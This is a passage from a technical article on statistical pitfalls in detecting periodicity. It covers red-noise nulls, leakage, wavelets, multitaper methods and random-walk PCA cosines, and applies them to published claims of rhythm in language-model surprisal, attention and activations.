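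A longer series doesn't reduce this scatter. Doubling $n$ doubles the number of frequencies, but the estimate at each frequency still comes from two sums. White noise over 2,048 tokens gives 1,023 estimates. About 51 of them will exceed the 5% line, and the largest will typically be 7.5 times the average.

Searching through many frequencies therefore produces false alarms even when the noise model is right. In a 32-value series, 15 frequencies follow this distribution; the highest does not, because its sine is zero at every step. If an analyst tests each of the 15 at the 5% level, white noise has a $1 - 0.95^{15} = 54\%$ chance of showing at least one "peak". By Vio and Andreani's formula, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% requires a threshold of $-\ln(1 - 0.95^{1/15})$, or 5.7 times the average instead of 3. For 1,023 frequencies, the threshold is 9.9 times the average.

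### Persistent noise in a white-noise test

The spectrum of AR(1) noise, relative to white noise of the same variance, is

$$S(f) = \frac{1-\phi^2}{1 - 2\phi\cos 2\pi f + \phi^2}.$$

The spectrum of a first-order autoregressive process with positive $\phi$ falls smoothly from low frequencies to high ones, with no peak at any period. At $\phi = 0.8$ and $n = 32$, its value at the lowest nonzero frequency is $0.36/0.0707$, about 5 times the white-noise level. An estimate passes a 5% white-noise test if it exceeds 3 times that level. At this frequency the threshold is only $3/5.1$ of the estimate's own average, and the estimate exceeds it about 55% of the time.

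| Period (steps) | Power relative to white noise | Chance of passing a 5% white-noise test |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.1 | 55% |
| 16 | 2.2 | 26% |
| 10.7 | 1.2 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.2 | almost none |

Across all 15 frequencies, the chance of at least one false peak is about 70%, and nearly all of these peaks have periods of 8 steps or more. Correcting for the number of frequencies raises the threshold to 5.7, but the chance is still 38% because the correction assumes the same average power at every frequency.

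These figures also assume that the analyst knows the true variance. The sample variance of a short persistent series is usually too low, which makes its slow fluctuations look larger by comparison. In a white-noise test that uses the series' own variance, power at the lowest frequency exceeds the significance threshold nearly three quarters of the time.

### Red-noise tests

Climate researchers dealt with this problem in the 1990s. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Allen and Smith (1996) gave a physical argument against the white-noise test. Anything that stores heat keeps part of its temperature from one moment to the next, so a temperature record cannot be white noise, and an analyst learns nothing new by rejecting white noise. The same holds for the residual stream. Allen and Smith instead used AR(1) noise as the null model. Noise with two or more steps of memory, like Yule's, can itself oscillate,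 so rejecting it is harder to interpret.

Allen and Smith's method slides a window along the series and finds the patterns that account for most of the variance across windows. It then compares the variance of each pattern with what simulated AR(1) series produce. Patterns chosen to fit a series capture an improbably large share of its variance even if the series is pure noise. They therefore recommend taking the patterns from the noise model when the aim is to detect a signal.

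Other researchers had reported an oscillation with a period of more than a decade in the global mean temperature record. When Allen and Smith tested that record against AR(1) noise, only the long-term trend stood out. They concluded that earlier work had considerably overestimated the evidence for such oscillations. The same test did detect several oscillations in an index of the Southern Oscillation, the air-pressure swing that accompanies El Niño.

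A simpler version works directly on the periodogram. Torrence and Compo (1998), in *A Practical Guide to Wavelet Analysis*, estimate $\phi$ from the series, compute the AR(1) spectrum and multiply it by 3 to get a 5% significance line at each frequency. In 506 seasonal values of Pacific sea surface temperature, with $\phi = 0.72$, they found a broad set of peaks at periods between 2 and 8 years that rose well above the noise background. The record holds about 16 cycles of the longest of these periods and 63 of the shortest.

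The same test is very hard to pass with a series of 32 layers. At $\phi = 0.8$, the line at the lowest frequency is 15 times the white-noise level. If the analyst scales the periodogram by the series' own variance, a 32-layer cycle must account for 95% of that variance to pass. A 16-layer cycle needs 42% and an 8-layer cycle 13%. With the correction for 15 frequencies, the 32-layer cycle would need 181%, so it could never pass. In a much longer series of 2,048 tokens with the same $\phi$, a steady 20-token cycle passes the corrected test with only 3% of the variance.

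Short series give estimates of $\phi$ that are too small, so the line is also too low at the lowest frequency. If $\phi$ is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.7, the false-alarm rate there rises from 5% to about 8%.

Ecologists and geologists have had to revisit published cycles for similar reasons. *Detecting cyclicity in ecological time series* (Louca and Doebeli, 2015) tested animal and plant populations from a large database against white noise and against a null model with memory. The results suggest that ecologists may have misread a significant number of populations as cyclic. The paper also does not count a maximum at the lowest frequency as a cycle, because the power has not been shown to fall at still lower frequencies. In geology, a 2011 reanalysis of four well-known sets of rock layers reproduced the claimed cycles in only one, according to the Geological Society. The Society infers that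 most published cycles of this kind in older rocks rest on unsound statistics, but other geologists dispute this.

### Leakage and zero-padding

The periodogram uses only waves that complete a whole number of cycles in the record. The power of any other oscillation leaks across these frequencies. For example, a sine wave that completes 4.5 cycles puts about 40% of its power at 4 cycles and another 40% at 5, so one oscillation can look like two. The rest of its power spreads across the whole spectrum.

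Trends also cause leakage. A straight line over 32 layers has no period, but its periodogram has 61% of the variance at a period of 32 layers, 15% at 16 and 7% at 10.7. Multiplying the series by a taper, a smooth weight that fades to zero at both ends, reduces leakage into distant frequencies, but it also widens every peak and gives less weight to the ends of the series.

Zero-padding, which appends zeros to the series, makes a periodogram look more detailed than it is. Adding 224 zeros to 32 values, for example, puts the frequencies 1/256 apart instead of 1/32, and the plot becomes a smooth curve. The new points only interpolate between the old ones, so padding doesn't separate two cycles that were blurred together.

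Padding can create a peak. Subtracting the mean makes the spectrum zero at frequency zero, so the padded spectrum of a series dominated by slow movement has a rounded peak with a drop on both sides. Louca and Doebeli's rule would not exclude such a peak. For a straight line over 32 layers, the peak is at a period of about 48 layers.

Uneven spacing between samples adds another kind of false peak. Training checkpoints are often unevenly spaced because researchers save them frequently at first and less frequently later. The common tool for such data is the Lomb–Scargle periodogram, which fits a sine wave at one frequency at a time. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017) warns that patterns in the sampling still cause spurious peaks and strongly correlated errors, as they do in an ordinary periodogram.

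### How many cycles a claim needs

Astronomers searching for periodic quasars ran into the problem of having few cycles. A quasar is the bright center of a galaxy, powered by matter falling into a black hole, and a steady oscillation in its light could be a sign of two black holes orbiting each other. In 2015, Matthew Graham and colleagues reported a 5.2-year period in the quasar PG 1302–102. They had about ten years of data, or about two cycles, and had selected this quasar from nearly 250,000 that they searched.

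In *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys*, Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016) compared two models of a quasar's light curve: a sine wave and a damped random walk, which is AR(1) noise in continuous time. The evidence for the noise model was stronger by a factor of more than $10^{60}$. The light curve looks smooth and wavelike, but its two maxima have different heights, which a sine wave cannot reproduce.

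They then simulated 100,000 series from each of two noise processes, with the same observing dates. Between 1 and 2 in every 1,000 met their criteria for periodicity. Most of these false periods were between 4.0 and 5.3 years, or about 2 to 2.5 cycles per record, and the strongest were near the longest period the search allowed. Giving the damped random walk a steeper spectrum raised the rate to about 1 in 200. These rates do not apply directly to the full survey, because the simulations were based on an unusually bright and well-measured quasar.

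The periodogram's scatter explains why false cycles are so long. In persistent noise, the slowest frequencies have the most power on average, and the power estimate at each frequency varies by as much as its average. One slow wave therefore often dominates by chance, and the series looks like one or two cycles of a sine.

Phantom periods were most common when the noise had a memory of 200 to 400 days, a twentieth to a tenth of the record. The seasons were nearly independent when the memory was much shorter. A much longer memory produced series that mostly showed trends, but detrending them brought the phantom periods back.

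In a preliminary test, Vaughan and colleagues found that true sine waves were hard to distinguish from noise when the record held fewer than two cycles and fairly easy to distinguish with about five. Five is a rough guide, since the number depends on the noise and the sampling. Requiring five cycles would limit credible periods to about 6 layers or less in a series of 32 layers, and to 2 rounds in a ten-round game, meaning that the players alternate every round.

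More data can show whether an apparent cycle is real, because a true cycle continues with the same period, while noise is less likely to keep matching it as the series gets longer. Researchers can sometimes lengthen a token series by generating more text, but the length of a series across layers is fixed by the model's depth.

A peak that passes a test against an AR(1) null may still be spurious. *Observational Signatures of Supermassive Black Hole Binaries* (2023) reports about 250 candidates from systematic searches and describes many of them as likely to be false. All of those searches assumed a damped random walk. If quasars have steeper spectra than that, as some detailed observations suggest, the null model produces too few false cycles. Simulating too much measurement error has a similar effect, because it adds white noise. When Vaughan and colleagues used the survey's overestimated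 error bars, the number of false cycles fell by more than a factor of ten.

### Bursts in wavelet plots

A periodogram covers the whole record at once, so it cannot show a rhythm coming and going. Wavelet analysis compares each stretch of the series with a short packet of waves, then repeats this for packets of different periods. This produces a map of time against period, on which a passing rhythm appears as a bright patch.

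Persistent noise produces such patches too. Neighboring points on the map come from overlapping stretches of data, so a chance fluctuation fills a region instead of a single point. Torrence and Compo show an example from AR(1) noise with $\phi = 0.7$, in which about 5% of the map lies above the 5% red-noise line, as expected. For the Pacific temperatures, the share was 4.9%, so the area above the line could not distinguish the real record from noise. Torrence and Compo relied instead on the clustering of the high regions between 2 and 8 years and in certain decades.

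Their simulations also let an analyst estimate how many false bursts to expect. For the common Morlet wavelet, points on the map are roughly independent when they are about 2.3 periods apart in time. A 2,000-token rollout then has about 44 independent stretches at a period of 20 tokens, and about two of them will exceed the 5% line by chance if the noise model is right. If the noise has $\phi = 0.8$ but the analyst tests against white noise, 37% of the map at that period will lie above the line.

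Wavelet maps are also unreliable near the ends of a series, where part of the wavelet extends past the data. For the Morlet wavelet, this zone is about 1.4 periods wide at each end. In a 32-layer series, the two zones meet in the middle at a period of 12 layers, so no part of the map is reliable at longer periods.

### Multitaper estimates and fitted backgrounds

Averaging several estimates reduces the periodogram's scatter. The multitaper method multiplies the series by several tapers, computes a spectrum from each and averages the spectra. The tapers are shaped to keep leakage as low as possible, and they are orthogonal, so the estimates are independent for white noise. UCLA's *MultiTaper Method (MTM)* recommends three tapers for typical climate records. With three tapers, the scatter falls from 100% of the average to 58%, and the 5% line falls from 3 times the background to 2.1 times.

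The method reduces frequency resolution. With UCLA's settings, each peak spreads by $2/n$ on either side. In a series of 32 layers, the peak from an 8-layer cycle would cover periods from 5.3 to 16 layers, and any cycle longer than 16 layers would merge with the trend. The method also includes a test for exact sine waves, but this test can break persistent noise into spurious lines that look significant.

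Any test for a peak needs an estimate of the smooth background around it. If the peak itself enters that estimate, it raises the background and makes the peak stand out less. A method by Michael Mann and Jonathan Lees avoids this by smoothing the spectrum with a median filter, which largely ignores narrow peaks, and then fitting an AR(1) curve to the result. When applied to the global temperature record, it showed no significant slow oscillation, which matches Allen and Smith's finding.

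An AR(1) curve levels off at low frequencies, but some spectra keep rising as frequency falls, as the spectrum of Mallappa's token confidence does. For these, the fitted background can be too low at the lowest frequencies, where false cycles are already most common. *Power Spectral Density Background Estimate and Signal Detection via the Multitaper Method* fits four background models and chooses among them with a statistical criterion.

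Vaughan (2004), in *A simple test for periodic signals in red noise*, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the periodogram against the logarithm of frequency. The test is strictly valid only for spectra that follow a power law. The fit is least certain at low frequencies, because few points lie there. By Vaughan's formulas, the background of a 32-value series is uncertain by a factor of 2.4 at the lowest frequency and 1.4 near the middle of the fit. Ignoring this uncertainty can greatly overstate the significance of a peak, so Vaughan asks for at least 99.9% confidence.

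Language model researchers can also run many prompts and average the periodograms. With 100 independent series, the scatter falls to 10% of the average, and a real bump in the spectrum becomes much easier to see. Averaging doesn't bring the frequencies closer together or remove leakage from a trend. Series by layer from one model are also not fully independent, because every prompt passes through the same weights. If one layer has an unusually large update, the same bump can appear in all 100 periodograms even when there is no cycle.

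## Claims of rhythm in text and in token-by-token activity

A series with one value per token can hold hundreds of cycles, so it avoids the worst problems of a 32-layer series. Its main difficulty is that many features of text recur at irregular intervals. If every clause opened with a surprising word, the same shape would recur without a fixed period, because clauses differ in length. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 describe patterns in such series using waves, spectra or the word "rhythm". Most of these patterns follow the structure of the text, and one is unrelated to the order of the tokens.

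### Waves fitted to clauses

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it, so unexpected tokens have high surprisal. In *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025) proposed that surprisal rises and falls periodically, with periods that match the units of a text. They used corpora in English, Spanish, German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese in which linguists had marked elementary discourse units, which are often single clauses. The English corpus has 347 Wall Street Journal articles and 19,443 units, averaging 13 tokens each. They computed surprisal with language models of about 7 billion parameters.

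Ordinary harmonic regression predicts a series from sines and cosines with fixed periods. Tsipidi and colleagues replaced the fixed period with $U_t$, the length of the unit that contains token $t$:

$$\hat{s}_t = \text{baseline} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\beta_{1,k}\sin\frac{2\pi k t}{U_t} + \beta_{2,k}\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{U_t}\right].$$

The wave with $k=1$ completes one cycle per unit, however long the unit is, and the wave with $k=2$ completes two. The baseline includes the token's length in characters, the previous token's surprisal, the token's position in the document, and flags for whether the token is within one, two or four tokens of a boundary.

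Tsipidi and colleagues measured the mean squared error on held-out documents. In English it fell from 9.91 for the baseline to 9.46 when the waves were scaled to discourse units, to 9.55 for sentences and to 9.73 for paragraphs. Across the six languages, waves scaled to discourse units cut the error by 4–9%. Shuffling the surprisal values as a control raised the English error to 10.8, and the choice of unit for the period no longer mattered.

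The shuffled control shows that surprisal depends on a token's place in its unit, but not that this dependence is an oscillation, because enough sines and cosines can reproduce any shape that repeats in every unit. For example, a single surprising token at the start of each 13-token unit produces six waves of equal amplitude, while a smooth rise and fall once per unit can be fitted with the $k=1$ wave alone. The English amplitudes for $k=1$ to 5 were 0.37, 0.33, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12, which is closer to the pattern produced by a sharp feature than to that of a single wave.

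That feature is a drop in surprisal just before a boundary and a jump just after it. In English, surprisal averages 1.79 for the last token of a discourse unit, 4.67 for the first token of the next, and 2.54 away from boundaries. The baseline flags mark closeness to a boundary but not which side a token is on, so they predict the same value before and after it. The waves can then improve the fit by supplying the missing drop and jump.

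We can estimate how much this matters from the published averages. Let $d_j$ be half the difference between the mean surprisal $j$ tokens after a boundary and $j$ tokens before it. A unit of length $L$ has two tokens at each distance, so giving the two sides separate flags would lower the mean squared error by about $2(d_1^2 + d_2^2)/L$. In English, $d_1 = 1.44$, $d_2 = 0.99$ and $L = 12.87$, so the reduction is about 0.47.

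| Language | Reduction in error from waves scaled to discourse units | Calculated reduction from separating the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| German | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Spanish | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Dutch | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Basque | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The calculation ignores very short units and any overlap with the other predictors, but the two columns are close in all six languages. A repeated shape at the boundaries would therefore fit about as well as an oscillation. Tsipidi and colleagues argue that the periodicity extends beyond the boundaries, because the waves remain significant with the flags in the model. This argument holds only if the flags distinguish the two sides of a boundary.

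They also tried waves scaled to whole documents, which do keep a constant period in tokens within each text, but these lowered the error only in Spanish and German. This is weak evidence against a regular rhythm, because the regression uses the same coefficients for every document and would miss waves that start at a different point in each one. Simple averages show surprisal falling before a boundary and jumping after it in every language, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on the regression.

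### Searching each document for a period

A method that looks for a constant period in each document separately comes from Ou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language*. It computes the spectrum of a document's surprisal and compares its peaks with those of shuffled copies. The steps are:

1. Shuffle the surprisal values 100 times, compute a spectrum each time, and record its tallest peak.
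2. Keep any peak in the real spectrum that is taller than 90% of those maxima. Its period is a candidate.
3. Compute the autocorrelation of the real series and keep the candidate only if it lies on a hill of that curve, moving it to the nearby maximum.

Comparing against the tallest peak of each shuffled copy corrects for searching many frequencies at once. But with a 90% threshold, about 10% of documents would produce a candidate even if their tokens were in random order. The observed shares were close to this chance level in three corpora: 8.8% of 2,499 Wall Street Journal articles, 10.4% of 500 documents from the Brown corpus, and 11.0% of 2,773 from the Chinese Treebank. Only a Chinese corpus of 50 documents in several genres was clearly higher, at 30%.

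After the autocorrelation step, 5–8% of documents remained in the three large corpora and 26% in the small one. This step adds less evidence than it seems to, because the autocorrelation and the spectrum are Fourier transforms of each other, and a chance peak in the spectrum therefore produces a ripple of the same period in the autocorrelation. Interpreting the final shares would require knowing how often shuffled documents pass both steps.

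The lengths of the detected periods do not appear to be due to chance. In a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles, a third of the periods were longer than 150 tokens, while only 3.6% of paragraphs were that long. Ou and colleagues infer that something other than clauses, sentences and paragraphs causes the long periods, perhaps topics. Shuffled text would rarely produce such peaks, because only 1.3% of the frequencies on an evenly spaced grid have periods over 150 tokens. Surprisal therefore has more slow variation than white noise.

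However, shuffling destroys slow drift as well as cycles, so a comparison with shuffled data can't tell them apart. The median article in that corpus has 523 tokens, so it holds only 2.6 cycles of a 200-token period. Vaughan and colleagues found most of their false quasar periods at 2 to 2.5 cycles per record. Testing the long periods requires an autocorrelated null model, such as AR(1) noise fitted to each document.

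Some of the shorter periods are real, and readers can see the cycles in the text. One article consists of television listings in a fixed format, and its surprisal repeats about every 52 tokens. Another lists interest rates in paragraphs that average 62 tokens, and its detected period is 61 tokens.

Ou and colleagues checked their results with Tsipidi and colleagues' regression, using each document's detected period in place of $U_t$. For Wall Street Journal articles that passed both steps, the wave with $k=1$ was significant, with an amplitude of 0.20. The test is partly circular, because Ou and colleagues had already used the same surprisal values to select the period. But the regression uses the same coefficients for all documents, so the result also requires the waves to start at a similar point in their cycle. This could happen because documents open with high surprisal, when the model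 has little context. The fitted wave peaks about a tenth of a period after the start.

Documents with detected periods had lower regression errors than the rest, but this was already true of the baseline without waves, where the error was 16.3 for periodic articles and 18.6 for articles with no candidate period. Adding waves scaled to discourse units cut the error by 16% in the periodic articles and 17% in those with no candidate period. In the small Chinese corpus, the cuts were 7% and 10%. Such waves therefore reduce error no more in documents that the method classes as periodic than in other documents.

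The chance rate matters less in a comparison between human and machine text, because both go through the same test. Among BBC news texts, the test detected a period in 14.8% of human articles and 30.1% of continuations by Llama 3 70B. Repeated phrases or sentences explain only part of the gap, since they appeared in 11 of 150 periodic machine texts that Ou and colleagues sampled. The gap shows that surprisal values are ordered differently in the two kinds of text, but either stronger cycles or stronger drift in the machine text could produce it.

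### A spectral detector that ignores order

*SpecDetect* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a Fourier transform to distinguish human from machine text, but its score hardly depends on token order. The method takes each token's log-probability, which is surprisal with the sign reversed, and subtracts the mean. It then computes the Fourier coefficients $X_k$ and sums their squared magnitudes. A higher total means the text is more likely to be human.

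Parseval's theorem gives this total without any Fourier transform. For a series of $n$ values,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}|X_k|^2 = n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})^2.$$

The theorem holds because the sines and cosines in the transform are orthogonal and, apart from a constant factor, have the same length. The transform therefore only rotates and rescales the series, treated as a vector with $n$ coordinates, and rotation preserves its length. This is why a periodogram can divide all the variance among frequencies.

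Eight values that alternate between +1 and −1 have all their power at a period of 2 steps. If the four positive values come first and the four negative values last, 85% of the power is at a period of 8 steps and the rest is at 2.7 steps. The total power is 64 in both cases because the values are the same.

For a text of $n$ tokens, SpecDetect sums the spectral energy only at frequencies up to $n/2$, since the higher frequencies repeat the same values. If $n$ is odd, the score is exactly $n^2/2$ times the variance of the log-probabilities. If $n$ is even, the energy at the highest remaining frequency counts in full instead of half, so token order has a small effect, typically under 1% of the score for a text of 150 tokens. Shuffling the log-probabilities would therefore leave the detector's decisions almost unchanged.

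Luo and colleagues tested the detector on text from 12 source models, using the older model GPT-J to compute the probabilities. It still ranked a human text above a machine text 89% of the time on average, compared with 76% for average log-probability and 88% for Lastde, a more complex method that does use order. The detector probably works because models usually generate high-probability tokens, while people more often choose improbable words, so human text has a wider spread of log-probabilities.

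Luo and colleagues argue that the frequency domain reveals a difference that noise hides in the original series. Total power cannot do this, because by Parseval's theorem it is the variance of the series multiplied by a factor that depends on length. Their ten comparison methods do not include the variance itself. The length factor also makes a long text look more human than a short one with the same variance. This did not favor either class in their tests, because each human text had a machine counterpart of equal length.

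They also tried features that do depend on order. The spectral centroid, which measures how fast a series fluctuates on average, overlapped heavily between human and machine text. The features that separated human from machine text measured overall power, either across the whole text or in short windows. Power summed over windows is also a weighted sum of squares, so its 0.97 correlation with total power is expected.

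SpecDetect shows that a spectral feature can classify texts well even if no oscillation exists. Accuracy on new texts is good evidence that a feature is useful, but evidence for a rhythm has to depend on order, so a feature that shuffling does not change cannot provide it. A feature that does depend on order can still classify poorly. For example, treating a text as machine-written whenever Ou and colleagues' method finds a period would correctly identify 30% of the Llama texts and wrongly flag 15% of the human ones.

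### The preplan-and-anchor rhythm

Attention weights also form token-by-token series. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a "preplan-and-anchor rhythm" in which a model attends to earlier text, writes a word that introduces the next step, and then writes a token that later tokens repeatedly attend to. The study used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on grade-school math problems.

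An attention head assigns each token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and the weights sum to 1. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by how far back they look on average. They averaged the weights of the nearest-looking 30% into a local map $A^{\text{loc}}$, and those of the farthest-looking 30% into a global map $A^{\text{glob}}$. Windowed average attention distance measures how far back the local heads look from token $t$, with distances capped at $W$:

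$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W).$$

Future attention influence is the average attention that token $s$ receives from the global heads at a range of later tokens $\mathcal{T}(s)$:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}(s)} A^{\text{glob}}_{t,s}.$$

The training experiments used a cap of 10 tokens and a range of 10 to 100 tokens ahead. Peaks in attention distance mark the "preplan" tokens, and high influence marks the "anchors".

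Li and colleagues claim that this pattern recurs with no fixed period, so the usual errors of spectral estimation do not apply. Alternating peaks and valleys in a plot of attention distance are weak evidence by themselves, because white noise has a peak every three steps on average. The link between attention distance and influence is stronger evidence. On 70 problems, 52.5% of influence peaks came at or just after a peak in attention distance, compared with 36.9% when peak positions were random.

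Average entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, was 0.36 at peaks in attention distance and 0.24 at random positions. Random positions are a lenient null because they don't preserve the spacing of the peaks. Shifting one whole series against the other would preserve it. Phrase boundaries could also produce peaks in both attention distance and entropy, without one step preparing the other. The higher entropy at the peaks resembles the jump in surprisal after clause boundaries, and the two may have the same cause.

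An intervention by Li and colleagues gives independent evidence that the anchors matter. They replaced single tokens with other likely candidates, let the model continue, and measured the overlap between the new continuation and the original, defined as the number of content words in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.53 after changes at high-influence tokens and 0.63 after changes at low-influence ones. The high-influence change had the larger effect in 87% of trials.

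Li and colleagues also used the metrics in reinforcement learning. They started from GRPO, a standard method that gives every token in an answer equal credit if the answer is correct and equal blame if it is wrong. They multiplied the credit or blame by up to 1.5 at selected tokens. The table gives the average score on five math benchmarks for models trained on answers of up to about 1,000 tokens.

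| Tokens with extra credit | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Random | 37.1 | 39.6 |
| High entropy | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Preplan tokens | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| Anchors | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Both, with credit shared between them | 39.2 | 43.2 |

On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the combined method raised accuracy from 52.6% to 63.1%, while random selection reached 55.0%. When the extra credit went to the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens instead, the 8B model's math average fell to 32.5. The metrics therefore select tokens that are useful to train on, and selecting tokens at random or by high entropy doesn't explain the gains.

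These results give less evidence about the timing of preplan tokens and anchors. Crediting either group alone produces at least half of the gain. Sharing credit between them adds 2.7 points on Countdown over crediting the better group alone, but about a point at most on the math averages, and only 0.1 points when the 4B model trains on answers of up to 8,000 tokens. Training with extra credit on the first tokens of clauses would show whether attention identifies anything that sentence structure does not. Li and colleagues call the pattern a regularity useful for assigning credit, rather than a complete theory of reasoning.

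### Run length and the words "loop" and "mirror"

The broadest claim is about what models write about themselves. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing and invent words for what it found. Dadfar recorded the norm (the length) of the layer 5 activation vector at each token. Across 50 runs, those with more words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular" tended to have higher lag-1 autocorrelation of the norms (correlation 0.44).

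Run length could produce this correlation. Longer runs contain more of almost every word, and their norms have more time to drift, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation without any looping. Dadfar tested ten common or task-related words against five activation measures. Sixteen of the 50 correlations were significant, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. The strongest was 0.65, between the word "the" and spectral power. The word "pull", the prompt's name for each numbered observation, had a correlation of 0.40 with autocorrelation, almost as high as the 0.44 for "loop". With 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the "loop" correlation is about 0.18 to 0.64.

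A partial correlation would remove the part that length explains. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between word count and autocorrelation, and $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are their correlations with run length, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If both correlations with length were 0.4, the 0.44 would fall to 0.33. If both were 0.6, it would fall to 0.13.

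Dadfar chose not to correct for length when testing words about the self, arguing that length is a result of introspection and not a confound, since a model that examines itself more deeply writes more. Even if that is right, a word that tracked only length would pass the same test, so passing it does not establish the claim that "loop" tracks the activations. Dadfar did correct for length in a test of the word "surge" in ordinary descriptive text, where the correlation with peak norm stayed at 0.58.

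The main defense is a comparison with 25 descriptions of subjects such as roller coasters and knitting. These were substantially longer and contained nine times as many "loop" words, yet the correlation between the count of those words and autocorrelation was only 0.05. An effect of length depends on how much length varies between texts, so the descriptions' greater length does not support Dadfar's argument that such an effect would have appeared there too. The comparison is also imprecise, because 0.44 and 0.05 differ by only 1.6 standard errors on the standard test for two independent correlations.

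The results from a second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, are stronger. Runs with more words such as "mirror" and "reflect" had more low-frequency power in their norms, with a correlation of 0.62. Raw Fourier power grows with length, as Parseval's theorem implies, so Dadfar divided it by the number of tokens. After this correction, the correlation for "mirror" was still 0.60, but those for the common words fell below 0.13. A correlation of 0.45 between "resonance" and mid-frequency power disappeared, so it was entirely due to length. In descriptive text, the correlation for "mirror" was −0.09, which differs from 0.62 by 3.2 standard errors.

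Length therefore does not seem to explain the "mirror" result, but the result is not evidence of an oscillation either. Dadfar describes low-frequency power as the strength of slow oscillations, although any drift produces it. The runs typically began with full sentences and became sparser, which could make the norms drift. Repetitive text is another possible cause, because repeating phrases can raise both the word count and the regularity of the norms.

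Dadfar proposes a better test for future work, which is to check whether autocorrelation is higher around the word "loop" than elsewhere in the same run. That would hold run length constant. Comparing equally repetitive passages would also separate the effect of the word's meaning from that of the repetition around it.

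## Why principal components of ordered data look like sine waves

Activations and weights have thousands of numbers at each step of a series, so analysts often reduce them to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA) before looking for patterns. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction that captures the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each direction is a principal component. A vector's position along a component is its score, and a component's explained variance is its share of the total variance.

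Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that the PCA scores of a random walk in many dimensions are cosines. Because PCA doesn't use the order of the vectors, a smooth wave in the scores can look like a discovery even when the data are a random walk.

### From a random walk to cosines

In many dimensions, each new step of a random walk is nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The start and end are far apart, and the direction of greatest variance separates early points from late ones. The direction of second-greatest variance separates the middle of the walk from both ends.

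To derive the exact shapes, take a walk $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$ of $n$ steps in $d$ dimensions, starting from zero. The noise vectors $\xi_t$ are independent and have an average squared length of 1. Stack the positions as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the noise vectors as the rows of a matrix $R$. Each position is the sum of all the noise so far, so

$$X = LR,$$

where $L$ has ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above. PCA first subtracts the mean position, which amounts to multiplying by a centering matrix $C$. The scores on component $k$, read in order of time, are then proportional to the $k$-th eigenvector of the $n \times n$ matrix

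$$C L\,(R R^T)\,L^T C.$$

The entries of $RR^T$ are dot products between noise vectors. The diagonal entries are squared lengths, close to 1. The others average zero and have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. In high dimension $RR^T$ is therefore close to the identity matrix. Replacing it with the identity leaves $CLL^TC$, which contains nothing random, so all high-dimensional random walks of $n$ steps have nearly the same scores, apart from scale and sign.

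Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein find the eigenvectors with an approximation that holds for large $n$. A shorter route works for any $n$. Taking differences undoes summing, so for series with zero mean, the inverse of $CLL^TC$ is the operation that replaces each value $u_t$ with

$$2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1},$$

or with the difference from its only neighbor at either end. Apply this to $u_t = \cos\left(\pi k (t-\tfrac12)/n\right)$. Because $\cos(a-b)+\cos(a+b) = 2\cos a\cos b$, the result is the same cosine multiplied by $2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n)$. The cosine is symmetric about both ends of the series, so the end values fit too. The eigenvectors are therefore cosines, and in a long walk component $k$ traces $\cos(\pi k t/n)$.

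The variance along component $k$ is the inverse of that multiplier:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

All the $\lambda_k$ together sum to $(n^2-1)/6$, so for large $n$ the explained variance of component $k$ is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first three principal components of a random walk explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, so the first two together explain 76%. The formula for these percentages does not depend on the length of the walk, and even a ten-point walk in high dimension gives 62% and 16% for the first two components. Finding that two components explain three quarters of a path's variance is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the path has a simple structure.

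Component $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles over the series, so the first moves steadily from one extreme to the other, and the second moves to the opposite extreme and returns. Plotting one sinusoid against another gives a Lissajous curve. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the second component plotted against the first is a parabola. By a similar identity, the third plotted against the first is S-shaped. The parabola can look like a process that heads toward one goal and changes direction halfway through.

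Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched these curves. Their proof assumes far more dimensions than steps, but the first few components match the curves with far fewer dimensions than that. Each coordinate is a one-dimensional random walk, and the $n \times n$ matrix sums their contributions, so chance errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Gaussian noise, the first component typically contains a trace of the second cosine with a relative size of about $0.67/\sqrt{d}$, which is 13% in 25 dimensions and 7% in 100.

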